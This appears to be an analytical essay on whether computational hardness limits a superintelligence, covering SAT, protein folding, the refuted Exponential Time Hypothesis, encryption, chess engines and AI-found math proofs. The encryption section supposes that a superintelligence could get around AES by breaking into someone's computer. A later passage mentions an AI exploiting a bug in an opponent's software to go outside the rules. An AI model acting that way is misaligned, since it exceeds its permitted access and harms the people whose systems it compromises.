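According to lecture notes from MIT, SAT is often easy in practice, but some practical instances still take solvers exponential time. Random puzzles are a good source of such instances. A random 3-SAT puzzle with far fewer than 4.26 rules per switch usually has many solutions, and a solver finds one quickly, while one with far more has plenty of contradictions. Near 4.26, a puzzle may or may not have a solution. Solvers have long been unable to prove that such a puzzle has none, even at well under a million switches, though they cope with much larger industrial problems, which have structure they can exploit.

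Approximation can also be hard. If every rule in a 3-SAT puzzle involves three different switches, a random setting breaks each rule with probability 1/8, so it obeys seven-eighths of them on average. In 1997, Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on seven-eighths is NP-hard, even for puzzles in which some setting obeys every rule. The tour of Sweden is a problem of a type that is easier to approximate. An agent that wants a good approximation needs either a problem like that or instances that are easier than the worst case, and a worst-case theorem doesn't show which instances the agent will meet.

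### Protein folding

Naam's example of protein folding has since become a test of his argument. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In 1969, the biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a chain of 150 amino acids could in principle take 10^300 shapes. Specifying one shape takes about 1,000 bits of information. Testing them all, at one every trillionth of a second, would take about 10^280 years, yet many real proteins fold in seconds or less.

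The hardness proofs concern simplified models. In the most common one, each amino acid is a bead on a grid and either avoids water (H) or tolerates it (P). The best fold has the most contacts between H beads, not counting neighbours on the chain. On a flat grid, the chain H-P-P-H can take five distinct shapes, and only the U shape brings the two H beads together. A chain of 100 beads can take more than 10^41 shapes. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved it for a flat one.

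These proofs construct special chains whose best folds encode the answers to other hard problems. Natural proteins are unlikely to resemble those chains. Natural selection favours proteins that fold reliably, and a protein would not fold in seconds if reaching its shape required solving an NP-hard problem. If a protein does get stuck in a shape other than its best fold, biologists want to know that shape.

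In 2020, DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, while the next best entry's was 2.8. The program had learned from about 170,000 known structures.

AlphaFold 2 first looks up related sequences from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it has learned from known structures. It repeatedly refines its estimate of how the positions relate to one another, then gives coordinates for the atoms and a confidence score for each amino acid. It never goes through the 10^300 shapes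 or simulates the protein folding.

Much of this is the recognition and lookup that anonymousaisafety expects of a superintelligence, and AlphaFold 2 tends to fail where the sceptics would predict. DeepMind found that the program's accuracy dropped substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences. But in 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov showed that it could judge which of several candidate structures was most accurate without any related sequences. They argued that it had learned an approximation of the physics of folded proteins, and that it mainly used the related sequences to find the right region to search.

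By 2024, its successor AlphaFold 3 could also predict how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Both versions normally give static structures, but some proteins have no fixed shape and others switch between two. In 2024, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested both versions on proteins that switch shape. The programs captured both shapes for 35% of the proteins that were probably in their training data but for only one of seven that weren't, and some of the successes seemed to come from memorisation.

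AlphaFold does not contradict the proofs by Berger, Leighton and Crescenzi's group, because it predicts the structures of the kinds of protein that evolution produced, not the best fold of an arbitrary chain. Those predictions were mostly what biologists wanted. Learned knowledge made a hopeless search feasible, but AlphaFold learned from structures that people had spent decades collecting in laboratories.

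### The Ingenia theorem

In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by machine learning. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and the best learning methods anyone could devise. She has to find a program, below a set size, that responds to situations as a human might. The program needs to do only slightly better than chance.

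The proof compares Ingenia's task with the learning problem of deciding whether some small program fits a source of data perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than chance. That problem is intractable under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP. According to the argument, if Ingenia had an efficient method for her task, she could run it on the data and test the resulting program on fresh examples. She could conclude that a perfect program existed if the test succeeded and that none existed if it failed, so she would have solved the intractable problem.

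Michael Guerzhoy published a rebuttal later that year, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He pointed out that the intractable problem covers arbitrary sources of data, while Ingenia only has to learn from human behaviour. A method that worked for human behaviour might fail on the contrived sources that make the intractable problem hard. Guerzhoy argued that repairing the proof would require a precise definition of "human-like" and an account of the inductive biases of particular learning methods.

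The rebuttal seems decisive against the proof as published. The proof's mistake resembles the one about protein folding, since it treats the hardest imaginable data as if they occurred in nature. The theorem's standard for success is also very low, and language models already predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. One example can't refute a theorem about growth at very large sizes, but this one makes it hard to see what the result would rule out in practice. Guerzhoy showed only that this argument fails to rule out human-level AI through machine learning, not that machine learning can produce it.

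### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP, 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is that for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(δn) steps.

The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* overstates the hypothesis (ETH) when it describes it as the claim that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every answer. The best earlier algorithms needed about 2^(0.386n) steps for n switches. For 100 switches, that is roughly 4 × 10^11 steps, compared with 10^30 for trying every answer. ETH allowed algorithms that lowered the 0.386 further, as long as it never got arbitrarily close to zero.

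AI models refuted this 27-year-old hypothesis in October 2026. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, OpenAI's model found its refutation on 16 October, and a computer finished checking the proof the next day. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm without human input, also on 16 October. In "The Exponential Time Refutation", a 28 October post on the blog *Computational Complexity* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), Lance Fortnow called OpenAI's announcement that week's big news.

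Both algorithms count all the settings that obey the rules, which is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

where O hides a constant factor. The exponent is n divided by a quantity that grows without limit, so for large enough n it falls below δn for every positive δ. If the number of rules per switch is bounded, the log log n disappears, which gives the version that Aaronson (2026) announced on his blog.

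*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods using an example with three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. If the rules shared no switches, a program could count the solutions to each separately and multiply the counts, but it can't do that here because both rules involve switch 2.

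The method replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. It then scores each rule for each setting of the switches, multiplies the scores for each setting and adds up the products to get 5 − 2T. At T = 0 the rules are the original ones. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two parts, one with three solutions and the other with one, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total falls by 2 for each unit of T, so going back from T = 1 to T = 0 gives 5, the number of solutions to the original puzzle. The full algorithm uses more complicated curves and cuts large puzzles into groups that each contain a shrinking share of the switches. This fits well with Yudkowsky's definition of an insight as knowledge about the structure of a search space.

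The improvement is useless in practice because √log n grows so slowly. Even for 10^80 switches, about one for every atom in the observable universe, it is less than 14 (using natural logarithms), and the hidden constant can easily cancel that. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant were 3, OpenAI's general bound would beat trying every setting only above about 10^126 switches. They also traced the actual constants in OpenAI's proof for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, and found that it guarantees a saving only when the combined number of switches and rules takes more than a billion binary digits to write down.

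Anthropic's paper also states that its algorithm is not meant for practical use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) presents an improved version, but even that overtakes the best earlier methods on general 3-SAT only at an estimated 2^(8.6 billion) switches. Majdoddin also proves that, within his cost model, no algorithm in a broad family that includes Anthropic's could overtake them below about 2^6000 switches, so a practical method would need a different idea.

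In theory, though, the result applies well beyond 3-SAT. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extends the saving to any search whose answers a computer can check in a given number of steps. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026) notes that the strong version of ETH is false too. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed ETH or its strong version. Brunner and colleagues show that many of them still hold in a slightly weaker form if 3-SAT can't be solved in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. That assumption goes back to 1990, and the new algorithms don't contradict it.

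The new running time is still far above any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. A separate AI proof in November concerned VP and VNP, algebraic relatives of P and NP. As Eurasia Review explains, that proof doesn't settle P versus NP either.

The refutation supports one of Gwern's less prominent points, that a supposed barrier may be only a widely believed conjecture. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, told AFP he felt vindicated. But Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field, and the refutation would not help a superintelligence solve a real scheduling problem. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* adds that proving strong limits on general computers without assumptions like ETH is far beyond current techniques. Most claims that no intelligence could ever compute something efficiently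 therefore remain conjectures.

### Strong encryption

Problems that people have made hard on purpose are the most likely to stay hard. Cipher designers want every message to be difficult to read without the key, whereas evolution favoured proteins that fold easily.

AES-256, the cipher that encrypted a million zeros in faul_sname's example, has 2^256 possible keys, or about 1.2 × 10^77. The right key is easy to recognise, but a key with one wrong bit produces output that looks as random as output from a key with 100 wrong bits. The AI model that deciphered the letter of 1809, by contrast, could improve its key one sign at a time because a partly correct key produced some plausible French.

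A computer that tested 10^18 keys per second would need about 4 × 10^51 years to try every 256-bit key. Just counting through the keys on a conventional computer at the temperature of deep space would take at least 3 × 10^54 joules, about as much energy as the Sun emits in 2.5 × 10^20 years. Reversible computers could in principle avoid this energy limit. A quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm to reduce the search to about 2^128 steps, but at a billion steps per second it would still need about 10^22 years.

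This assumes that AES has no serious weakness, which nobody has proved. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough, because a cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every key, not just the hardest ones. The evidence is mostly that cryptographers have looked for a serious weakness for decades and haven't found one. An attack on the full AES-256 published in 2011 still needed about a third as much computation as brute-force search.

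AI has begun to test such assumptions. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, which had already found errors in the code that implements cryptographic algorithms, could also find mathematical flaws in the algorithms themselves. One result was an attack on a weakened form of AES. Another was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that nobody had yet adopted as a standard. The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates of the cost of breaking its three versions:

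| Version | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Attacking the smallest version now takes about 67 million times less computation, and Anthropic released code that breaks it. The two larger versions remain impractical to break, and the attack still takes exponential time. The result is a reason not to trust an estimate of the computation needed to break a young scheme, but the much older AES has withstood far more scrutiny.

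The refutation of ETH seems not to have affected encryption. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* says it doesn't directly break existing systems. Tamindir reports that Williams asked OpenAI about this early on, and that the company had checked and was reasonably confident that nothing broke.

The figures for AES also assume that the key is random and secret. Attackers often bypass the cipher. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has done this, including stealing keys, tapping links that carried unencrypted data, planting bugs in hardware and weakening the software that generates random numbers. A superintelligence that could never search 2^256 keys might still read the message by breaking into the computer of someone who has decrypted it.

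## Search and learned knowledge in game-playing programs

Chess is better than cryptography for measuring how far knowledge can replace search. Cipher designers try to leave an attacker no useful knowledge except the key, but a chess program can combine knowledge and search in any proportion, and researchers can judge each combination by how well the program plays. They can also turn off the search and measure how much playing strength remains.

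### Searching a tree of moves

A chess program can search by building a tree of positions. The current position is at the root, each legal move leads to a new position, and the opponent's replies branch out from there. Following every line to the end of the game would take far too long, so the program stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula or neural network that estimates how good a position is. A crude one adds up the values of the pieces, counting a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9.

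Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The evaluation function scores the nine resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers favouring White:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score if Black replies well |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +2, +3 | +1 |
| B | −2, +4, +5 | −2 |
| C | 0, +1, +6 | 0 |

White should choose A. Move C leads to +6 only if Black blunders, and a program has to assume that Black won't.

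A program that starts with A can skip four of the nine positions. After calculating that A is worth at least +1, it scores the first reply to B at −2. Black's other replies to B no longer matter, because this one already makes B worse than A. The first reply to C rules out C in the same way. This method, alpha-beta pruning, always gives the same answer as a full search, but the number of positions it skips depends on the order in which it examines them. If the program tries B, then C, then A, and reads each row from right to left, it must score all nine.

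If every position has b legal moves, a full search to an even depth of d half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn) reaches b^d final positions. Alpha-beta pruning needs to score only 2b^(d/2) − 1 of them if it always tries the best move first. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so six half-moves lead to 729 million positions, of which a perfectly ordered search scores 53,999. Good guesses about which moves to try first can reduce the number of positions scored by a factor of about 13,500 without making the answer worse. Ignoring unpromising moves reduces the number further. A program that considered only three moves at each turn would reach just 729 positions, but it would miss any win that began with a move it had ignored.

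### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined an average of 200 million positions per second, according to its designers' slides for the chip conference Hot Chips. Two decades later, DeepMind (2018) reported that its program AlphaZero examined about 60,000 per second, compared with roughly 60 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program. Demis Hassabis told VentureBeat that a human grandmaster probably looks at about 100 positions per decision, which is close to Newell and Simon's figure from the 1970s. If each program had three minutes for a move, the totals would be:

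| Player | Positions examined for one move | Main source of chess knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 36 billion | Chess books, experts, grandmaster games |
| Stockfish (2018) | 11 billion | Programmers' handcrafted rules |
| AlphaZero | 11 million | Games against itself |
| Human grandmaster | About 100 | Study and practice |

AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing six, according to Scientific American. It examined about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, so it clearly got much more out of each one. The difference in computation was smaller, because AlphaZero's neural network did far more arithmetic on each position than Stockfish's formula did.

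Even Stockfish did not come close to trying every possible move. ChessBase's *The future is here*, about an earlier match between the two programs, estimates that slowing Stockfish by a factor of 900 would have reduced its search depth by roughly eight moves. If these are half-moves, each one multiplied the work by only about 2.3, although a position has about 30 legal moves.

AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random play. Given a position, its network outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. Monte Carlo tree search then explores the position, spending more visits on moves that the network rates as probable or that have turned out well so far, and the program plays the move with the most visits. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the visit counts and its predictions match the final results. The next search therefore starts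 from better guesses and produces better training data.

DeepMind says training AlphaZero took about nine hours for chess and 13 days for Go. Go had been much harder for conventional programs. There are about 2 × 10^15 ways to play the first six half-moves on its 361-point board, and a machine with Deep Blue's speed would need four months to search them all. Nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for Go by hand, either.

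### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues from this kind of history that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Adding human knowledge helps within the span of a typical research project, so researchers keep doing it, but it tends to complicate a system and make it less able to benefit from more computation. Many computer-chess researchers, who had been working on methods that used human understanding of the game, were dismayed when Deep Blue won. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people played.

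This is the main historical argument against Lenat and Feigenbaum's knowledge principle, and it seems to count against anonymousaisafety's argument too. If search and computation keep outperforming knowledge-based methods, a superintelligence might not need the known formats and rules of thumb that anonymousaisafety describes.

The scientist Michael Nielsen replies that Deep Blue was also a triumph of expert knowledge. Its designers tried to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, and added others to deal with known weaknesses of chess computers. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), who built it, list its search hardware, complex evaluation function and database of grandmaster games among the reasons for its success. Nielsen considers AlphaZero much better evidence for Sutton's argument, because its designers gave it no chess knowledge beyond the rules.

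AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching far fewer positions. Sutton counts learning as well as search among the general methods that can use huge amounts of computation, and learning produces a prior. After training, AlphaZero's network gives most of the probability to a few moves before the search has examined any of them. The history of chess programs is therefore strong evidence against writing knowledge by hand, but it doesn't show that capable systems can do without knowledge. It also suggests that a system's knowledge need not come from people, so it isn't necessarily limited to what humans have written down.

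### Playing without explicit search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a program could play chess with learned knowledge alone. They used the chess engine Stockfish to score every legal move in about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on Lichess, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. This produced 15 billion scores and would have taken one machine about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the score from the position and the move. To play, the program scores each legal move once and picks the best, without examining any of the opponent's replies.

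The network's rating in fast games against people on Lichess reached 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with search (95.6%). Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network can't have solved most of them from memory.

The network's rating against other programs was only 2299. People tend to resign lost positions that a program would play on, which may partly explain why its rating against people was higher. Programs may also punish the occasional tactical mistake more reliably, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. In a tournament among programs, the version of Stockfish that supplied the training scores was rated 412 points higher than the network. Under the usual rating formula, Stockfish would be expected to take about 91% of the points in games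 between them.

The phrase "without search" also needs some qualification. Stockfish had searched to produce the training scores, so the experiment moved the search from play to training. The network was bad at finishing games it had nearly won, because it gave many winning moves the same top score and could drift between plans until it made a mistake. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all had a winning chance above 99%. The network's input left out most of the game's history, so they also had to add a check for draws by repetition.

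Ruoss and colleagues also measured what search adds to a good network. They tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on it, in three ways:

| Program | Move probabilities only | Predicted results only | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela with search would be expected to score about 96% against a version of itself that used only the network's move probabilities, without search. Even a network with extensive learned knowledge therefore played much better with a search that was tiny compared with Deep Blue's.

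Search is more valuable in unfamiliar positions. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar but weaker network to copy Stockfish's best moves, then entered it in tournaments against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish. The network came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. It came last in Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king and Black has to capture them all.

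This is roughly what anonymousaisafety would expect, since the network's knowledge became less useful as the game changed, while its opponents could search as before. But the network didn't "concede defeat". About 96% of its moves in Horde were legal, and it won 107 of its 500 games. On Lichess, where most players also rely partly on memorised openings, its rating was about the same in Chess960 as in ordinary chess.

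### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that never searches explicitly might still do something similar internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in Leela's network, which keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares as it processes a position. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If the network looks ahead to the checkmate, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

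To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered position in which the winning move was weaker. They then copied the numbers for one square from that run into a run on the original position. Copying the numbers for the square of the third half-move, such as h4, had an average effect large enough to cut the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from an unrelated square would typically have cut it only to about 37%. They also trained a simple program to read the third half-move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the network had random settings.

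This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, but Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. They also followed only one line of play in each. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found faint traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh half-move, and evidence that the network considers alternative lines.

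Even when the internal look-ahead finds the right move, the network doesn't always play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the network's first choice at an intermediate stage of processing but not at the end. The look-ahead seemed to work normally, but the last stages shifted towards safer moves. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, which is usually a bad idea in ordinary games. When the researchers reduced the network's attention to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Explicit search was also effective, with the procedure used in Leela's training spending an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move.

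Without search, a chess network can miss an immediate win. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which White can give checkmate in one move. A newer Leela network gives that move a probability of 28.8% and a more cautious move 35.8%, apparently because it gives too much weight to defensive considerations involving the pawn on g2. A search of a single half-move would find the mate. A learned preference that is nearly always right can still be wrong in a position where a short search would find the correct move.

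### Trading training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search learned knowledge can replace. He used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, because its difficulty can easily be adjusted by changing the board's size. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training computation let him cut the computation used for search during play by a factor of about 15 without losing strength, until almost no search remained.

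Whether extra training is worthwhile depends on how often the program will play. Suppose training takes 10^16 operations and each move takes 10^10. Increasing training to 10^17 operations adds 9 × 10^16 operations and saves about 9.3 × 10^9 per move, so the savings match the extra training after roughly 10 million moves. For a problem that comes up only once, searching would take less computation. Jones explains the difference by noting that search has to improve the answer in only one position, while training has to improve it across all of them. A similar choice arises when a language model uses inference-time compute, the computation a trained model performs while answering, on a single hard question.

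Jones also found that a program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. A simple model in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins, gives the same result. If one player draws 100 numbers and the other 200, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the second player wins with probability 200/300. Jones noted that the match may be a coincidence, but it would be consistent with more computation giving a player more ideas to choose from. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similarly regular gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago.

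Performance in Hex rose smoothly with computation, without the jump that Jones had wondered about and that might have meant a network had found a key insight. This fits Hanson's expectation of many small improvements better than Yudkowsky's emphasis on a few deep insights, although Hex's rules are so simple that there may be few deep insights to find.

Perfect play takes much more training. The amount required grew sevenfold each time Jones made the board one row and column larger. Training to perfect play on a 9 × 9 board took about three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, a 19 × 19 board would take about 97,000 years on the same card.

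### Endgames that no principle explains

Programs don't need an evaluation function for chess endgames with few pieces, because exhaustive search has solved them. An endgame tablebase lists the outcome of every position with up to a certain number of pieces. Programmers build one by working backwards. They mark every checkmate, then every position in which the player to move can reach one, then every position in which all moves lead to a win for the opponent, and so on until there is nothing left to mark. Any remaining positions are draws.

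The tables for seven pieces cover more than 400 trillion positions. In one of these, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence. Ordinary principles, such as bringing the king to the centre, don't explain why most of those moves are right. A move is correct because every alternative takes longer or gives up the win, and showing this requires checking an enormous number of positions.

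A simpler explanation may exist that nobody has found, but this isn't guaranteed. The tables have a short description, since a small program containing the rules can generate them, but that program has to do a vast amount of computation. If no shortcut exists, a superintelligence would also have to do that computation or look up the result. It couldn't do this for the whole game of chess, which has at least 10^44 possible positions. Going through them at 10^18 per second would take about 3 × 10^18 years.

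How much this matters outside chess depends on which real problems resemble long endgames. In most of chess, a player with good judgement can find strong moves without solving the game, and needs only to be better than the opponent. Greater intelligence could be a large advantage in designing a medicine or a machine if those problems are similar, but it would help much less if the few designs that work are scattered through an enormous space with nothing to distinguish them in advance.

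### Games without instructions

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks how far Sutton's lesson extends beyond the problems on which search and learning have already succeeded. Chess is unusually well suited to both. A chess program has the exact rules and the full board position, can list every legal move and can recognise a win with certainty. It can also simulate the game perfectly, so it can play millions of practice games without learning anything false about how the pieces move.

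Someone trying to identify an unknown file format or a new law of physics has none of these advantages. There is no complete list of hypotheses to search, and a simulation is only as accurate as the theory behind it. More search in a faulty simulation may only find better ways to exploit its errors. Success at chess is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would cope when it had to work out the rules, or of what it could do by going outside them, for example by exploiting a bug in its opponent's software.

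Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, studied people who had to discover the rules. Their players received no instructions beyond which keys to use and to finish quickly, much as the later benchmark ARC-AGI-3 leaves players to work out its games. The goal was to collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. The researchers changed the game's appearance to remove familiar cues while keeping its underlying structure the same, and recruited 120 new players for each version:

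| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Background that resembles platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes |
| Every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks that hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
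| All of these visual cues masked | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died about 40 times on average, compared with about three in the original, and moved around almost at random. Many gave up before finishing, so the true effect may be larger. General expectations mattered more than specific knowledge. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell objects from their surroundings, or couldn't assume that similar-looking things behave alike, than when they couldn't recognise a key or an enemy.

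Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning program on a smaller game, because the new graphics might have been harder to see. The program needed about 4 million actions with either the original or the unfamiliar graphics, while people needed about 3,000 with the original and 6,500 with the unfamiliar ones. Removing visual similarity nearly doubled the number of actions the program needed, but removing the other cues made no significant difference. The researchers attributed the increase to the program's type of neural network, which is built on the assumption that similar patterns mean similar things.

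Chess programs also need far more experience than people do. The version of AlphaZero that Ruoss and colleagues tested had learned from 44 million games, whereas someone who played 20 games a day for 80 years would play 584,000. Human players also learn from earlier generations' discoveries, but the difference is still enormous. AlphaZero overtook people at chess by learning from much more evidence, which it probably used less efficiently than they do. A machine can take the same approach wherever it can easily get that much practice.

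Prior knowledge can also stop a player from searching where searching would help. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, a robot shared the screen with a princess, and the empty space around them contained hidden rewards. The human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

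## How current models reach new results

AlphaZero could play as many practice games as it needed, and the rules always determined the winner. An open problem in mathematics has no solved examples, so it is a better test of what a system does when no known answer applies. AI models solved hundreds of these problems in 2026. The models' developers published many of the proofs but few of the failed attempts, so the evidence about how the models work comes mostly from dates, citations and occasional figures for computing time.

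### Long reasoning, many attempts and a checker

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and spends roughly the same amount of computation on each, so it can do very little computation on a hard question if it answers immediately. A reasoning model writes out its working first, which lets it split the problem into parts, try an idea and abandon it. Writing out the working is the simplest use of inference-time compute. In UW News' *AI Researcher Discusses the New Version of ChatGPT*, the computer scientist Niloofar Mireshghallah explains that older models tended to get stuck on early mistakes because they had to continue from what they had already written. In 2024, OpenAI's o1, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for an earlier model.

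Extra computation helps only a model that can use it. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, did well on a set of visual puzzles from the organisation ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* argued that GPT-4 could not have matched o3's result with any amount of added computing power.

Developers can also run many attempts in parallel and keep those that pass a check. Mathematicians can use Lean, a programming language for proofs, as an unusually strict checker, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. A less reliable checker can pass more wrong proofs than correct ones. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct, and a reviewer passes every correct attempt but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, the reviewer passes 100 correct proofs and 999 wrong ones.

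Models have not always been good at reviewing mathematics. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* describes a test with 99 deliberately flawed problems, which were contradictory or had no clear answer. No model detected the flaw in even half of these problems, though newer models have since replaced those tested. Longer reasoning helped the models solve more of the sound problems but not spot more of the flawed ones.

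Lean certifies only the statement that someone wrote in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI paper on the equations of fluid flow did not match the paper's argument. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

### The chance per attempt

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

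| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.997% | practically certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Repeated attempts turn a small chance of success into near certainty, but only if the chance isn't too small to begin with. Suppose a proof depends on ten choices, such as which known theorem to apply next, and each has 1,000 options. A system that picks at random finds the right combination once in 10^30 attempts on average. If training has taught a model to pick the right option half the time, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average, so 1,000 attempts have a 62% chance of producing the proof. Both systems generate and test candidates, so the difference of 27 orders of magnitude in their success rates comes entirely from the prior the model learned in training.

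However, the prior has to be good at every step. A model with a one-in-ten chance of getting each of ten choices right would need about 10 billion attempts. If it could check each choice before making the next, it would need only ten tries per choice on average, or 100 in total. A partly correct key gives a codebreaker the same advantage, and a model that can notice a dead end in the middle of its reasoning needs far fewer attempts for the same reason.

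Repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent in practice. A success rate of 1% over many problems could mean that the model has a 1% chance on each problem, or that it always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the rest. After 100 attempts per problem, it would solve about 63% of them in the first case and 1% in the second. More attempts don't help if the model never generates the idea that a problem requires.

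OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that an internal model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and used an average of three hours of computing for each solution it found. If each group counts as one problem, the model solved about one in 11.

Even a computer that checked 10^18 candidates per second could test only the strings of up to nine characters in three hours, so the model can't have been trying every possible proof.

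### From finding old solutions to writing new ones

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom maintains a database of them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved 10 unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others, according to AIChief. Bloom replied that the model had only found solutions that other people had already published (Live in the Future, 2026), and Weil deleted the post.

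This was lookup, as anonymousaisafety would have expected, but it wasn't trivial. Bloom's database listed the problems as open because he didn't know of the solutions, and a paper can settle an Erdős problem without mentioning Erdős or using his wording. The episode is also a reason to be cautious about later claims, since an answer that is new to the person asking may already have been available to the model.

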